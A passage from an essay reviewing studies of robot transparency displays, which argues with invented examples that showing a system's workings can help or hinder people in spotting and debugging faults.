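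Many failures had little to do with the display. Participants typed their commands into a window that looked like a messaging app, and some chatted to the robot as if it would answer anything, although it understood only certain commands. Others got it to follow them but never told it that they had arrived. The display may have helped people stay within the robot's sight. Among people who completed the task, those with the live display moved their figure out of sight 6.7 times on average, compared with 9.2 times for the rest ($p=0.07$). Staying in sight requires some idea of what the robot can see, so it is a rough test of prediction.

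People who rated the robot as less human-like were more likely to succeed. The preprint gives the p-value as 0.0158 in one place and 0.0518 in another, on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold. Hindemith and colleagues think that treating the robot like a person led people to expect too much flexibility from it, but they accept that the causation could run the other way. If they are right, the phone study's result is a concern for designers, because the app made R5 seem more alive.

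### Clear models and missed mistakes

Letting people see how a system works may even make them worse at catching its errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) studies statistical models that make predictions, not robots, but it separates the outcomes more carefully than most of the robot research. It starts from the idea that nobody can measure interpretability directly. Researchers can only change things that may affect it, such as the number of inputs or whether people can see the model's workings, and then measure the results. The paper measures whether people can work out what the model will predict, how far they depart from its predictions, and whether they notice its errors. People who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes.

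An invented example shows how this might happen. Suppose a screen on the care robot's dock estimates the minutes left to charge with the formula

$$\text{minutes}=5\times(20-\text{battery reading}).$$

At 8:00 the robot's battery reads 12%, so the estimate is 40 minutes. One nurse sees the formula, checks the arithmetic, finds it correct and expects the robot at 8:40. Another nurse sees only "Ready at 8:40". With no arithmetic to check, she glances at the dock and notices that it is unplugged. The formula works only if the battery is charging, and the first nurse was too busy with the numbers to question whether it was.

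Extra information can use up the attention people need to spot a problem. It can also make them too confident to look for one, a risk Winfield and colleagues note in tools for explaining models.

Felzmann and colleagues' review of robot studies found that transparency had mixed effects on how people judged a robot and assigned blame. Such judgements don't show whether anyone would have caught a mistake.

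### Few studies ask anyone to find a fault

None of the experiments with R5 involved a fault. They tested whether people understood a robot that was supposed to be working properly. The apartment study counted only the participants' own mistakes.

The earlier study *Why robots should be technical* (Hindemith, Vollmer and colleagues, 2020) tested whether telling people about a robot's technical concepts would correct their mental models. Participants watched videos of people interacting with a robot, and those who had learned how it functioned were better at recognising when something went wrong. Even so, only about a third could detect errors that depended on how the robot's state machine worked, a state machine being a program that moves between fixed states according to its inputs. As in the apartment study, people who saw the robot as less human did better.

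Recognising that something has gone wrong is only the start of debugging, since an engineer still has to find the cause.

The Java Whyline experiment tested whether a tool helps people debug and found a clear benefit, but it used desktop software. The track tests of CW-Net, the concept display for self-driving cars, exposed real faults but used a single driver and no comparison group. For robots, the most direct evidence remains the account by R5's builders of how a live trace helped them find an intermittent fault, also without a comparison.

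If half of engineers could find a given fault without a display and 80% could find it with one, a trial would need about 39 engineers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual standard of significance. Few engineers know a particular robot well enough to repair it, so they are harder to recruit than visitors to a science centre. Giving each engineer several faults to find would reduce the number needed, as long as solving one did not reveal the answer to the next.

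### What could reconcile the results

Much of the disagreement may come from the tasks, because a display can help people answer questions without helping them act. The people who watched R5 had plenty of time, nothing else to do and questions whose answers were partly written on the display. People in the apartment had to act under time pressure, and knowing what a "behaviour" was did not tell them which command to type.

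Overload probably matters too, though the robot studies don't establish it. The Bath display showed little more than six labelled drives because the researchers had hidden the lower levels of the plan. They could have tested for overload by showing some viewers all the levels for the same length of time. If those viewers had described R5 less accurately than the others, overload would have been a good explanation.

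The displays also differ in faithfulness. ABOD3 highlights a drive when the planner actually uses it, so a viewer who reads the highlighting correctly learns something true about the program. A made-up reason could make people feel just as well informed. Experiments that measure only feelings or trust cannot detect this difference, and the more persuasive display would score higher. Asking people to describe the robot's behaviour is a better test, but they could also do well on it after seeing a made-up reason that happens to fit what the robot usually does.

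For debugging, it matters most whether the display can show the **kind of fault** the robot has. The care robot's display shows a clock fault plainly but makes a faulty battery sensor look exactly like a flat battery. Suppose 40 engineers work without the display and 40 with it, and half of each group gets each fault. The results might be:

| Fault | Found without the display | Found with the display |
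|---|---|---|
| Clock | 8 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Battery sensor | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Both together | 18 of 40 | 22 of 40 |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. An engineer who sees 15% on the display may assume that the battery is flat, whereas one without a display has no reading to rely on and may test the battery with her meter early on. In the totals, the display would appear to help slightly, but it helps a great deal with the clock fault and does harm with the sensor fault. A study that used only the clock fault would recommend the display to everyone, and one that used only the sensor fault would advise against it.
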